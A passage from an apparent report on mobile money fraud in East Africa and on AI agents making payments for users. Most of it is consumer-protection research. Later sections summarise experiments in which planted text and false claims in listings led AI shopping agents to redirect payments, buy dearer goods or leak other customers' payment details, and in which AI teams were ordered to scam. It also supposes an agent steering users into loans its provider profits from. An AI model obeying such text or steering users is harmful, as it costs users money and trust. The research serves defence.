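| Fraud by cash agents | The cash agent inflates commission claims | The operator's checks before it pays commission |
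| Insider fraud | An employee registers SIM cards in other people's names or leaks records | Limits on what staff can do alone |
| Mule accounts | Someone's account receives stolen money and passes it on | Identity checks at registration and monitoring of incoming transfers |

SIM swaps are rare but can be very costly. Safaricom reported in October 2025 that it had investigated 47 cases of SIM swap fraud in a year, up from 11 the year before (allAfrica's *Kenya*, 2025). It had earlier put malicious swaps at 40 in every 750,000, or about one in 19,000. A medical practitioner lost over 13.9 million shillings after sending 200 shillings to someone he took for a client's wife (TNX Africa's *Fraud ring leaves pharmacist devastated after losing Sh13.9 million in SIM-swap scam*).

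TechCabal's *How M-Pesa’s new number masking feature could stop thousands of scams* explains that until recently every M-PESA payment showed the payer's phone number to the recipient, who could sell it to SIM swap fraudsters. Safaricom planned to start hiding the numbers on 24 March 2026 (Amadala, 2026, *Safaricom to mask sender’s mobile number on M-Pesa to curb fraud, nuisance*). Without masking, an AI agent that shops for a user would give the user's number to another stranger each time it paid a new seller.

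Cash agents are attractive targets because they hold more e-money than most customers. The Star (2025) described a man who pretended to withdraw cash, claimed the money had gone to the wrong number and asked the cash agent to call Safaricom for a reversal. When nobody answered, she followed his instructions and sent him everything she had. Cash agents can also cheat by overcharging customers or claiming commission they haven't earned.

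With an insider's help, fraudsters can steal large sums using few SIM cards. Prosecutors charged a Safaricom employee with registering five phone numbers using other people's identity cards, according to Law and Power Kenya. Others allegedly linked those numbers to the accounts of members of a police savings society and withdrew nearly 13 million shillings. That is about 2.6 million per SIM card, more than a hundred times the higher of the two Fuliza averages. Techpoint Africa reported that M-PESA operators who knowingly allowed the withdrawals could face money laundering charges.

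SIM cards for mule accounts don't seem hard to get in bulk. K24 Digital reported that police in the town of Mumias arrested two people with more than 5,000 Safaricom cards and a registration phone.

AI agents would mostly help with scams carried out through calls and messages. But Safaricom identified in-person deception as the biggest contributor to social engineering, its term for manipulating customers into giving up information or approving payments. A scam that involves visiting a shop still needs a person to go there, although an AI agent can write the script.

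Some of these tricks would also work on a customer's own AI agent. An agent that reads text messages could treat a false "sent by mistake" notice as real and return money that never arrived. A better-designed agent would always check the account's transaction record first, which a hurried or frightened person often fails to do.

### How many people the scams reach

According to ScamWatchHQ, fraudsters targeted 80% of Kenyans in the second quarter of 2024, 9.8% of mobile money users have lost money directly to fraud, and 8% filed an official complaint. These figures are rough at best, since the same site repeats the claim about 123,000 SIM cards as established fact. The 8% also does not show how many victims don't report fraud, because a person who deletes a scam text has been targeted but has little reason to complain.

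Safaricom reported an 82% fall in fraud incidents for the year to March 2026, short of its 90% target, and recovered 46% of reported losses, according to *Safaricom Dismissed 118 Employees in Fraud Cases* (Wakoba, 2026). The 118 dismissals were up from 113 a year earlier, and the company referred 14 cases to law enforcement, twice as many as before. More dismissals could mean more insider fraud or better detection of it. Safaricom's figures cover only fraud that the company detects or customers report, so they leave out losses that people didn't report because they were embarrassed or thought the money was gone for good.

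If AI agents made scams cheaper to attempt, the share of people targeted would probably rise first. Losses might rise much less, because people would ignore many of the extra attempts.

### How operators use AI to detect fraud

M-PESA handled 46.4 billion transactions in the year to March 2026, or about 1,470 a second, according to Techweez's *Safaricom Detected 1.25 Billion Cyberattack Attempts in 2026* (2026). People can review only a tiny fraction of these, so software has to flag the ones that look suspicious. By then Safaricom was using more than 70 AI and machine-learning models (Musoba, *Safaricom Steps Up AI Investments as Tech Spending Hits Sh10.4 Billion*, 2026), though some were for other purposes.

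M-PESA's current platform scores payments for risk in real time, Khusoko reported. Safaricom has credited machine-learning tools with helping it find money laundering through betting companies, according to TechCabal's *How Safaricom’s AI exposed money laundering in Kenya’s betting boom* (2025). It has also credited monitoring and analytics with helping it recover 953 million shillings in inflated commissions, about twice the alleged Fuliza loss. Both involve patterns across many transactions, which a person checking payments one at a time would struggle to see.

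Scams that trick customers into paying are harder to spot because the account holder enters the PIN. Safaricom and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, built a graph neural network to detect these scams. This type of model learns from the links between accounts as well as from each payment. Tech in Africa reports an F1 score of 89%, a measure that combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of scams caught.

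A model with a good F1 score in testing can still raise many false alarms in use if scams are rarer among real payments than in the test data. M-PESA handles about 127 million transactions a day. If a model wrongly flagged one legitimate payment in 10,000, it would stop or delay more than 12,000 a day.

Capitec's *Stopping fraud before it happens* reports that the South African bank's AI tools stopped more than 394,000 scam payments and saved customers 673 million rand in the 2026 financial year. The bank also closed over 80,000 mule accounts. These are Capitec's own estimates. The bank can also see both a customer's account and their behaviour in its app, which a mobile operator serving basic phones cannot always do.

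Operators can also help other companies check for fraud. Safaricom's Daraja 3.0 added APIs for fraud detection and identity verification. In South Africa, mobile operators offer banks SIM swap alerts and a service called Scam Signal, which targets authorised payment fraud (GSMA's *Scam Signal launches in South Africa to tackle APP fraud*).

The Fuliza group left many of the traces that a model of links between accounts is designed to detect. Several phone numbers shared an identity card, thousands of new borrowers sent money towards a small set of accounts, and SIM cards stopped working after a few days. Even a fixed rule might have caught 90 deposits a day into a young man's personal bank account. It is not public how much of this Safaricom and the banks were monitoring in 2022, but nobody reported the scheme to the police until August.

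Fraudsters with AI agents could disguise repetitive payments by varying their size and timing at almost no cost, but hiding the links between accounts is expensive because it takes more identities, mule accounts and people to collect cash. Models that follow these links should therefore remain more effective than models that look for repetitive behaviour. They should also wrongly flag fewer honest customers whose AI agents pay quickly, regularly and in the middle of the night, which a model trained on human habits could easily mistake for fraud.

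## Ghana's overcharged customers and the evidence on consumer protection

Mobile money customers also lose money to cash agents who overcharge them and to lenders whose fees they don't understand. In a field experiment in Ghana, overcharging fell by about 72% after researchers told customers the official prices, how to report a cash agent, or both. An AI agent could give customers the same information and file the complaint for them. It could also push its user towards expensive short-term loans if its provider profits from them. No known study has measured either effect in mobile money, so the evidence below comes from people who dealt with cash agents, complaint lines and a lender without help from AI.

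### How the Ghana experiment worked

Mobile money operators in Ghana set the fees, and cash agents may not change them. *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information* (Annan, 2023) tested whether cash agents in 130 villages and small towns in eastern Ghana kept to those fees.

Annan hired local residents to pose as ordinary customers. They carried cash, followed a fixed script and made transactions that a tablet picked at random from 12 types. One was a deposit of 160 cedis (about $31) into another person's account, for which the official fee was 1.60 cedis. Once out of the cash agent's sight, they recorded what they had paid, and any charge above the official fee counted as an overcharge.

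Before the experiment, cash agents overcharged on 22% of these transactions, by an average of 3.3 cedis, or 64 cents. Most of the overcharging happened in over-the-counter transactions, which the cash agent carries out, leaving the customer little to check. When asked for the official fee on two sample transactions, customers were right 42% of the time and cash agents 80%.

In a survey, 59% of customers believed that a cash agent had overcharged them. Annan compares this with the 22% of transactions that were overcharged and concludes that customers overestimate the problem. The comparison is weak because one figure is a share of customers and the other is a share of transactions. At a rate of 22%, someone who made five transactions would have a 71% chance of being overcharged at least once.

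Annan then assigned the 130 places at random to four groups.

| Group | Places | What customers learned | Change in share of transactions overcharged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 31 | Common official fees, and to ask for the official price list | −18 points |
| Reporting | 32 | A free number for the fraud department of MTN, the largest operator | −22 points |
| Both | 35 | All of the above | −21 points |
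| Comparison | 32 | Nothing new | None (rate of 29%) |

In each place, research staff worked with one randomly chosen cash agent and the households nearby. They visited three times over two months in late 2019, asked customers to repeat the information and left a paper copy. They then told the cash agent what the neighbours had learned, so the cash agent knew cheating had become riskier. Staff visited the comparison places too, so the attention alone is unlikely to have changed anyone's behaviour.

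### Less overcharging and more business

The hired customers returned in August 2020, about eight months later. Across the three groups that received information, the rate of overcharging was 21 percentage points lower than in the comparison places. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 38 points, so the true effect could be much smaller. The experiment was too small to show which kind of information worked best. Annan reported the same 21-point difference in the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025.

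Other cash agents in the same places cut their overcharging by about as much, even though the staff had not briefed them. This suggests that informed customers can protect their neighbours, at least where cash agents care about their reputation and can't easily tell who knows the prices.

Customers also used mobile money more. The value of their weekly transactions rose by about 46%, although the confidence interval runs from 1% to 91%. The share who saved on their accounts rose by 7.5 percentage points, from 62%. Cash agents' mobile money sales rose by about 55%. By Annan's rough calculation, the agents' daily earnings from those sales hardly changed, at 13.75 cedis instead of 13.60, because the extra business replaced the money from overcharging. Shops that sold other goods did better overall.

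Many cash agents may have cheated because they didn't know that honesty would pay just as well. Annan asked 58 of them to predict the effects of the information programme, and found that they had little idea how much more business lower charges would bring. Most of the 29 managers Annan asked at the operator expected the programme, which cost only about $4 per person, to have no effect.

Competition can also help. In a later experiment in rural Ghana, bringing new cash agents into villages cut misconduct by half, according to *Increasing Mobile Money Competition Improves Services* by Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a non-profit that runs field research on poverty.

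### Unclear fees and failed complaints in other countries

Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Kenya 2025*, report on IPA's interviews with 1,000 users of mobile money and similar services. The same team covered 1,001 users in *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Uganda 2025*. Interviewers approached people in markets and deliberately drew half the sample from the two largest cities, so the results don't represent either country as a whole.

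| Finding | Kenya | Uganda |
|---|---|---|
| Often or always learned the price before a transaction | 46% | 53% |
| Had a fee or deduction they didn't at first understand, past year | 16% | 25% |
| Paid an extra fee at their last visit to a cash agent | 0% | 8% |
| Sought help after losing money to fraud, unexpected fees or poor service | 43% | 27% |
| Got some or all of it back, among those who sought help over lost money | 41% | 20% |

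About a third of the people charged an unexplained fee never found out what it was for. In Uganda, 53% of the customers whom cash agents had overcharged thought the operator should compensate them, but only 18% knew how to make a formal complaint and 4% made one.

People may also remember cash agents as more open about fees than they are. In the Ugandan survey, customers recalled a visible price list at 73% of cash agents. IPA's undercover shoppers in Uganda saw one on 58% of visits, and cash agents told them the fee aloud on 4% of visits.

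Complaining can cost customers more than they lost. In Kenya, 36% of those who sought help spent money doing so, for example on phone credit or travel, at an average of $3.09. Spending that much to recover a 64-cent overcharge like those in Ghana would not make sense. Seeking help also took longer than people expected, and a quarter of the Kenyan sample had struggled to reach customer care in the past year.

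Annan cites earlier IPA surveys in which 42% of consumers in Nigeria and 33% in Uganda reported being overcharged by cash agents, compared with only 3% in Kenya. Software that checked cash agents' fees would therefore find little overcharging in Kenya, the country where AI agents already have the most ways to connect to mobile money.

In Nigeria, only half of the users who had trouble sought formal redress, according to IPA's *What Digital Financial Services Users Are Really Facing* (2025). Across Sub-Saharan Africa, about a quarter of mobile money account owners had sent money to the wrong person, and half of those senders did not get it back, according to CGAP's *Findex 2025 why financial inclusion needs to be more responsible*.

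The evidence from Côte d'Ivoire is more encouraging. In a repeated national survey, the share of people who completed transactions without cost information fell from 36% in 2022 to 6% in 2024. CGAP credits efforts by the authorities and providers to make prices clearer. Price information can therefore improve quickly without AI agents, although two surveys can't prove that these efforts caused the fall.

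### What borrowers in Malawi understood

The phone company Airtel offers small loans called Kutchova through its mobile money service in Malawi. Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson followed the loans from July 2019 to May 2020 in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (2023). Most eligible customers could borrow only 1,000 kwacha, about $1.40.

A customer who borrowed 1,000 kwacha owed 1,100 if they repaid within 15 days. The debt rose to 1,225 just after the deadline and to 1,325 after another 15 days. Airtel's published terms gave a late fee of 2.5%, but it charged 12.5%, then a further 10%. First-time borrowers could not learn this until they received a text message about a day before the deadline. The researchers found out only when they received the loan records.

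Many borrowers did not know the basic terms of their loans. In a survey of about 440 borrowers, 29% could state the initial fee, 47% knew when the loan was due and 46% knew that a late fee existed. Borrowers repaid only 38% of loans in full and on time, 47% in full but late, and the rest partly or not at all.

To find out whether access to the loans did harm, Brailovskaya and colleagues compared people just above the credit score needed to borrow with people just below it, who were very similar but could not take a loan. Those just above were 12 percentage points more likely to be satisfied with their finances, from a base of 55%. The study found no clear effect on savings, other debts or a broader measure of financial security. Access increased borrowing by an average of only about $2 over nine months, so large effects in either direction were unlikely. Only 12% of borrowers said they had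 ever regretted a loan.

The researchers also offered a random selection of the 26,467 newly eligible customers an automated phone lesson of about 15 minutes. It covered the fees, warned about default and suggested using savings or asking relatives instead of borrowing. About half of those chosen took part, in return for phone credit.

The lesson improved knowledge but also increased borrowing. The share who took a loan in the next nine months rose by 1.9 percentage points from 41%, and the share in default rose by 1.6 percentage points from 20%. About 65% of those who completed the lesson said it made the loans seem cheaper than they had thought. The lesson quoted the published late fee of 2.5%, which was wrong, but the researchers doubt that this explains the result because so few people had known about any late fee. Text messages with the same facts did not measurably change what people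 knew.

### Whether an AI agent would protect customers

The official price list is short, and an AI agent could easily work out that sending 160 cedis should cost 1.60. But customers in Ghana pay the overcharge in cash, so the electronic record looks normal even when a cash agent takes 165 cedis and credits 160 to the recipient. An AI agent could detect the overcharge only if the customer reported how much cash had changed hands, and could prevent it only if the customer asked about the price before paying. It would also need a reliable source for the price, since a dishonest cash agent could display a false list and experimenters have already tricked AI buyers into bad payments.

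An AI agent that worked only through an app would tend to fail to reach the customers who most needed it. About half of typical users of digital financial services in Uganda own a smartphone, and about two-thirds in Kenya, according to World Bank Findex figures that Blackmon and colleagues cite. Most of the Kenyan smartphone owners in their survey still preferred text menus to apps. Rural and poorer Ugandans were less likely to see a price list at a cash agent's shop, and poorer Ugandans were also less likely to have a smartphone.

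A phone line that customers could call from any handset would reach more of them. In eastern Ghana it would have to understand spoken Twi or Ewe, often over a poor connection, and answer while the cash agent waited. The phone lesson in Malawi shows that people will listen to an automated voice for 15 minutes, at least if they are paid. Any such service would also have to do better than Annan's sheet of paper and free phone number, which needed no smartphone and cost $4 per person.

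AI agents might add more by handling complaints. Most overcharged customers in Uganda didn't know how to complain, and an AI agent could find the right channel, write the complaint and follow it up for almost nothing. That would make a loss of 64 cents worth reporting. But if every Ugandan who lost money sought help and the success rate stayed at 20%, four in five would still recover nothing. The rate might even fall if operators received many more complaints without hiring staff to deal with them.

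Complaints can be useful even when they don't lead to refunds. In Ghana, giving customers a number to call reduced overcharging by 22 points, and a cash agent reported by customers could lose the right to trade. If cash agents expected an AI agent to report every overcharge, they might stop overcharging. This would only work if the operator read the reports and punished the cash agents who cheat.

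Checking published prices is not always enough, as the Malawi loans show. An AI agent that read Airtel's terms would have wrongly told its user that the late fee was 2.5%. To give the correct fee, it would have needed records of what other borrowers had paid, or at least the warning message.

An AI agent could have helped more with repayment. Some borrowers had enough money in their accounts when the loan fell due but didn't send it, so Airtel added the late fee and then took the money itself. About one in eight of all loans were late but cleared within a day of the deadline. An agent with permission to repay on time could have avoided the fee on most of these. On a loan of 1,000 kwacha, that would save 125 kwacha, or about 18 cents. Few customers would pay much for a service that saves them so little, so the company offering it would probably have to make money some other way.

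### Whether an AI agent would steer users into loans

Lending is one obvious source of income. In the Malawi study, borrowers who repaid late covered the losses from those who defaulted, and the lender got back on average about 105% of what it had lent. Brailovskaya and colleagues point out that the ideal customer for such a lender has the money to repay but ignores fees. An AI agent with access to customers' accounts and messages could easily identify these people by checking who receives regular income and who ignores reminders.

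Steering also requires users to respond, and in Malawi many did. Airtel normally made about 1,000 loans a week, but it made more than 2,000 on the day it advertised the relaunch to eligible customers. These loans had worse repayment rates than usual, and the lender recovered less than it had lent. This gives a lender good reason to aim its next offer at people with money coming in, and an AI agent could select them well.

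The steering might be hard for the user to notice. Suppose a Kenyan has 300 shillings in her account and asks an AI agent to pay a bill of 1,000 shillings that is due next week. The agent could wait for her wages on Friday, or it could pay now through Fuliza, an overdraft with access and daily fees. Because the bill gets paid either way, she may never learn that waiting was an option. The agent could do this only if it had permission to borrow, so a mandate limited to payments from her own balance would prevent it.

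More borrowing is not always harmful. The small loans in Malawi seem to have done slightly more good than harm on average. The Kenyan survey is more worrying, because 55% of mobile loan users had failed to repay a loan on time in the past year, and nearly half of all borrowers had cut back on food to repay debt. The survey can't show how those families would have managed without credit, but many of them would clearly have struggled to repay an unnecessary loan.

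The phone lesson in Malawi also makes steering harder to prove. Its designers had nothing to gain from the loans, and they recommended alternatives, yet borrowing rose. If users of an AI agent borrowed more, a regulator could not conclude from this alone that the provider had biased the agent. A better test would give the agent the same customer's request many times, changing only how much the provider earns from each option, and check whether the recommendation changes. The regulator could also check whether the agent mentions free alternatives, such as waiting for wages.

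Customers could avoid a biased AI agent if they had others to choose from. But Blackmon and colleagues found that one company has nearly the whole mobile money market in Kenya, and two companies share nearly the whole market in Uganda. An independent AI agent would need the operator's permission, or an unofficial connector, to see a customer's account and make payments. It would also need income that didn't depend on selling loans, such as user fees or public funding.

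An operator's own AI agent could plausibly be honest about cash agents' fees and still recommend the operator's loans too often. Overcharging by cash agents loses the operator business, as the rise in sales in Ghana shows, so the operator has good reason to help customers catch it. But the operator may also earn money when those customers borrow and forget to repay on time. Customers who had learned to trust the AI agent about fees might be less likely to question the loans it recommends.

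## Experiments in which AI buyers were tricked into paying

A seller or fraudster could also profit by deceiving a customer's AI agent. In laboratory tests, researchers planted false text where AI agents would read it and got the agents to pick the wrong seller, buy a more expensive product or redirect a payment. Most attempts worked on some models, but almost none worked on a few others. The purchases were simulated and none involved mobile money, so the results are better evidence of how AI agents fail than of how much mobile money customers would lose.

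### Microsoft's simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study AI agents trading with one another. AI buyers acted for customers, and AI sellers acted for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Each AI buyer searched the listings, messaged businesses, received offers and paid for one.

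Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking. The researchers valued an order at twice the average price of its items if it met every requirement, and at nothing otherwise. A customer's gain or loss was that value minus what they paid. If the items cost $10 on average, a customer who got everything for $9 gained $11. A customer who paid $9 at a restaurant without the parking they needed lost $9.

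Dishonest businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some of it was false advertising, such as fake awards, invented reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. The rest was prompt injection, in a basic version and a stronger one disguised as an emergency notice.

| Model | Effect of false advertising | Effect of prompt injection | Accepted the first offer |
|---|---|---|---|
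| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none | Almost none | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | Small | Small | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Small | Strong version diverted some payments | 87% |
| GPT-4o | Some | Diverted all payments | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Clear increase in payments | Diverted all payments | 80% |
| Qwen3-4b | Clear increase in payments | Diverted all payments | 100% |

Most of the first-offer rates come from a chart in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft blog post from November 2025, while the rate for GPT-4.1 is the paper's figure for contractors. In the paper, GPT-4.1 is among the resistant models, but a caption in the post describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model that resisted every attack is Claude Sonnet 4 in the post's text, but Sonnet 4.5 in the post's chart and the paper.

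Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly all the planted text but still took the first offer 93% of the time, so a model that resists manipulation may not compare prices. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If their test of first offers used identical businesses, as their test of search rankings did, taking the first offer cost customers nothing. In a market where prices differ, it would cost them money. It would also suit fraudsters, who can reply instantly because they have no stock to check.

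When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 4% with GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that the longer list led the AI buyers to contact more unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers.

### How AP2 records what a user allowed

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, is a set of rules that lets an AI agent prove it is authorized to pay. AP2 uses "mandate" more broadly than mobile money operators do, to mean either permission given in advance or the user's approval of one finished purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways of working.

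| Step | The user is present | The user is away |
|---|---|---|
| Before shopping | The user says what they want | The user also signs limits, such as a maximum amount |
| Filling the cart | The AI agent picks the items and the seller signs the cart | The same |
| Approval | The user sees the finished cart and approves it | The AI agent signs with its own key |
| Checks before payment | The approval matches the cart | The approval matches the cart, and the purchase is within the user's limits |

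Every purchase produces two signed mandates. One shows the seller that the AI agent may buy the items, and the other shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the cart the seller signed, so a fraudster cannot use a stolen payment mandate for a different cart. When the user is present, they approve the purchase on a screen that no AI model may control. The seller and the payment processor then issue receipts. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can show what each side agreed to.

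AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. AP2 relies on the user's limits to cap the loss instead of trying to keep agents from being deceived. AP2's roadmap includes e-wallets and instant transfers such as UPI, so these rules could eventually apply to mobile money.

Suppose a user signs a mandate for an AI agent to buy a solar lamp for up to 3,000 shillings. A seller lists a suitable lamp at 1,800 shillings and another at 2,600, and falsely states that the cheaper one is discontinued. The agent buys the more expensive lamp. The seller's signature is valid, the price matches the listing and the total is within the limit. The signatures prove that the user allowed a purchase like this and that nobody altered it afterwards. They can't prove that the cheaper lamp was still in stock, because nobody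 signed a statement about that.

The limit helped, since it would have stopped a lamp priced at 5,000 shillings. But the user still paid 800 shillings too much, and would find nothing in the payment records to support a complaint. Being present might not have helped the user either, since the approval screen would have shown only the more expensive lamp.

### Tests of AP2 against prompt injection

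Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to build an AI shopping agent based on AP2's rules and asked it for basketball shoes. With honest listings, it never ranked an irrelevant product first. When one product's description contained a planted instruction, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the request. In a separate test, a malicious user asked for other customers' data and got some in two of ten trials. Ten trials are too few for precise rates, since two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%.

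In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran AP2's own sample software unmodified and planted text in sellers' product descriptions. They then inspected the signed carts, which goes further than checking which product tops a list, because a top-ranked product hasn't yet been paid for.

| What the planted text did | Model | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
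| Told the AI agent to look up another customer's saved payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| Told it to change the cart, for example by raising a price or adding an item | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| Made a false claim that favoured a dearer product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73% |

The researchers reworded the instructions to make them work better. Attempts to look up another customer's payment methods succeeded 32% of the time with the first wording, 60% with the second and 90% with the third. A fraudster could refine the wording in the same way, but these results are for polished attacks, not the average dishonest listing. Google accepted the leak of payment details as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer to it.

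False claims are harder to defend against than planted instructions. A model can learn to ignore commands in a product description, but it has to read claims about stock and price to shop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a planted instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios and acted on a false claim in 9 of 32, though the scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough. The false claims also went undetected afterwards. When Louck and colleagues compared 68 of the resulting carts with the sellers' listings, their checks rejected none, because each cart held a real product at its listed price.

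The sample software for users who are present leaves AP2's limits empty, so these tests don't show that the limits fail. The researchers later applied limits to the results from another set of tests. A maximum set at the listed price would have stopped all 534 purchases with an inflated price, but none of the 597 in which the AI agent accepted an unrequested extra, since the extra didn't change the total.

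Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, looked for weaknesses across the whole AP2 protocol and listed 48 threats, eight of them high-risk. They demonstrated all eight on a test system they built themselves, because no complete public AP2 service existed. One of the eight involves manipulating what an AI agent reads before anyone signs. In their analysis, as in the other tests, the attacker does not need to forge a signature.

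### How current models perform

The Microsoft results are more than a year old, and every model in that study now has a successor. Tests published in 2026 give a more current picture, although they measure different things.

| Model | What the attacker attempted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Sell a dearer product with a false claim | 73% (63–81%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | The same | 67% (56–76%) |
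| GPT-5.5 | The same | 41% (32–51%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 1.2% (0.2–6.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Prompt injection, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Prompt injection, up to 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, writing code | Prompt injection, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |

The shopping results come from Louck and colleagues, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with the model in February, as reported by VentureBeat. Every attack on the model failed in one setting, but attacks often succeeded in another, so a provider's best figure may not apply to payments. An AI agent that taps through a mobile money app resembles the screen tests more than the coding tests.

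Opus 5 resisted false claims by treating them as unverified. It checked with the seller whether the cheaper product was available, suggested a third option or declined to recommend an unfamiliar expensive brand. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a July post quoted by Willison (2026). Cherny was describing his own company's product, but the shopping tests by outside researchers are consistent with his claim. Anthropic also reported that another of its models, Mythos 5, achieved the best score recorded up to then on a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan.

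Newer and more expensive models can be easier to trick. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted the false claim in 23% of trials, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, its successor in AP2's sample software, did so in 73%. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted it in 62%. An operator that tests one model and then lets the supplier upgrade it could therefore end up paying the same price for an agent that accepts false claims more often.

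Even these figures don't cover the newest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two newer ones on 9 November, about two months after Louck and colleagues published. Improvements in the most capable models would also take time to reach mobile money, because a payment service whose average transaction is about $17 has good reason to use a cheap model. In the shopping tests, the three cheap Flash-Lite models accepted the false claim between 23% and 73% of the time.

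Whether an AI assistant follows a false claim can also depend on how the claim reaches it. Louck and colleagues tested false claims on Google's consumer assistant. It rejected the strongest one in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but followed the same sentence in all twelve trials when it found it on a web page. It never made that mistake on a page without the claim. The assistant was only giving recommendations, and the trials were few, but the difference is too large to be chance. An AI agent that shops or reads a user's messages would mostly fetch text for itself, as the assistant did in the web page trials.

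### Which results should hold for mobile money

The basic weakness should carry over to M-PESA, because the false text persuades the agent before the payment rail is involved. Any AI agent that reads text from strangers and then decides whom to pay is exposed to it. Louck and colleagues tried the false claim on two unrelated AI agent systems, where it succeeded in 30 of 30 trials on one and 29 of 30 on the other, with no failures in the control trials. It also worked in ten languages, with success rates from 44% in Russian to 100% in German, Spanish and Japanese. The large differences between models should carry over too, so the choice of model is an important safety decision.

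The exact rates at which AI buyers were tricked in these experiments should not be assumed to hold for mobile money, where the real rates could be higher or lower. They could be lower because a real seller needs a registered number and the operator can close the account after complaints, whereas a dishonest seller in the laboratory was free to create and had nothing to lose. Operators also monitor payments for fraud, which none of these experiments simulated. The real rates could be higher because fraudsters would keep changing their text until it worked, while the dishonest businesses in Microsoft's market used fixed text.

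AI buyers' tendency to take the first offer probably depends most on the setting. Microsoft's AI buyers could pay as soon as one offer came in. A developer could remove much of the problem with a rule that makes the agent wait for three offers or for ten minutes. The tendency also matters little for bills or school fees, where there is only one seller.

None of the experiments tested people on the same false text, so they can't show that AI agents are easier to fool than their users. Mobile money customers already lose money to false messages. But a single lie could fool more agents than people, because a person who falls for it tells neighbours, while thousands of agents running the same model might all accept it on the same day.

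If a fraudster reached 10,000 AI buyers and the shopping rates applied, about 7,300 would accept the claim if they ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With Opus 5, about 120 would, though the uncertainty in the test puts the range at 20 to 650. That is a great improvement, but the fraud would still be worthwhile. These rates are averages over many different wordings, and a single wording might fool nearly every copy of a model or none at all.

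### A false merchant number

Suppose Wanjiku, a shopkeeper in Nakuru, owes her flour wholesaler 8,400 shillings, and her AI agent reads her messages and pays her bills. A fraudster who has heard about the delivery sends a message in the wholesaler's name, with the right amount and a new merchant number. The message only has to make a false claim, and it contains no hidden command. A forged paper receipt would work the same way on software that reads receipts, such as AI Pay.

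Suppose also that her phone's confirmation screen shows the amount, the merchant number and the name registered to it.

| Detail | What Wanjiku can see on the screen | What a simple AI agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 8,400 shillings, as she expected | It matches the message |
| Merchant number | Digits she probably doesn't know by heart | It matches the message |
| Registered name | A name that isn't the wholesaler's | Nothing, unless the operator supplies the name and the AI agent compares it |
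| Where the number came from | Not shown | The message, which it treats as the wholesaler's |
| Earlier payments | Not shown | Nothing, unless its developer gave it access to them |

The AI agent's checks all succeed because it is comparing the fraudster's message with itself, which would catch a copying error but not a lie. The registered name is more useful because it comes from the operator, and the fraudster's message can't change it. Wanjiku may still miss the fraud, because many small businesses might trade under one name and register under the owner's, so an unfamiliar name doesn't prove fraud. A fraudster could also register a name that looks like the wholesaler's.

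A better AI agent could look up its user's last dozen payments to a wholesaler, notice that the number has changed and ask the user to phone him before it pays. The AP2 tests suggest that few models would give such a warning unprompted. In one set, Louck and colleagues used product text that presented the wrong payee as an ordinary detail of the sale. Nearly all of the 27 models put that payee in the cart, and only Opus 5 pointed out the change to the user. The tests produced 634 redirected carts, which would mean the attack succeeded about 98% of the time if every model ran each of the 24 scenarios once. A list of permitted payees would have blocked all 634.

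If the AI agent needs Wanjiku's PIN, she has one chance to notice the unfamiliar name before the payment goes through. If the agent pays under a mandate that allows up to 10,000 shillings to any merchant, she sees the name only afterward, in a text message among the day's other confirmations, and may not learn that anything is wrong until the wholesaler asks for his money.

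## Simulated teams of AI agents running scams

Fraudsters could also run their own AI agents, with several working on the same victim. In simulations published in 2025, researchers ordered teams of AI agents to defraud the users of an imitation social network, and the most successful team got money from 41% of them. The users were also AI models. Each scam ended when the victim paid, so the simulations leave out the stages where mobile money fraudsters need SIM cards, mule accounts and people to collect cash. They also don't show that an honest user's AI agent would start defrauding anyone without being told to.

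### How the simulated scams worked

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a copy of Twitter with 100 ordinary users and 10 scammers, all played by AI models. Each ordinary user had an age, a personality and a bank balance. A recommendation system chose which posts everyone saw, favouring recent posts and popular accounts. Users could comment, send private messages or transfer money to one another.

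There were 28 types of scam, from fake charities to romance fraud. The scammers were told that they belonged to a malicious group and should get people to send money. They could recognise their partners' posts, message each other privately and read each other's notes on what had worked. Nobody assigned them roles, so they decided for themselves how to cooperate.

Ren and colleagues tested 16 models as scammers and measured their success by the share of ordinary users who lost money and the share of private conversations between scammers and users that ended in fraud.

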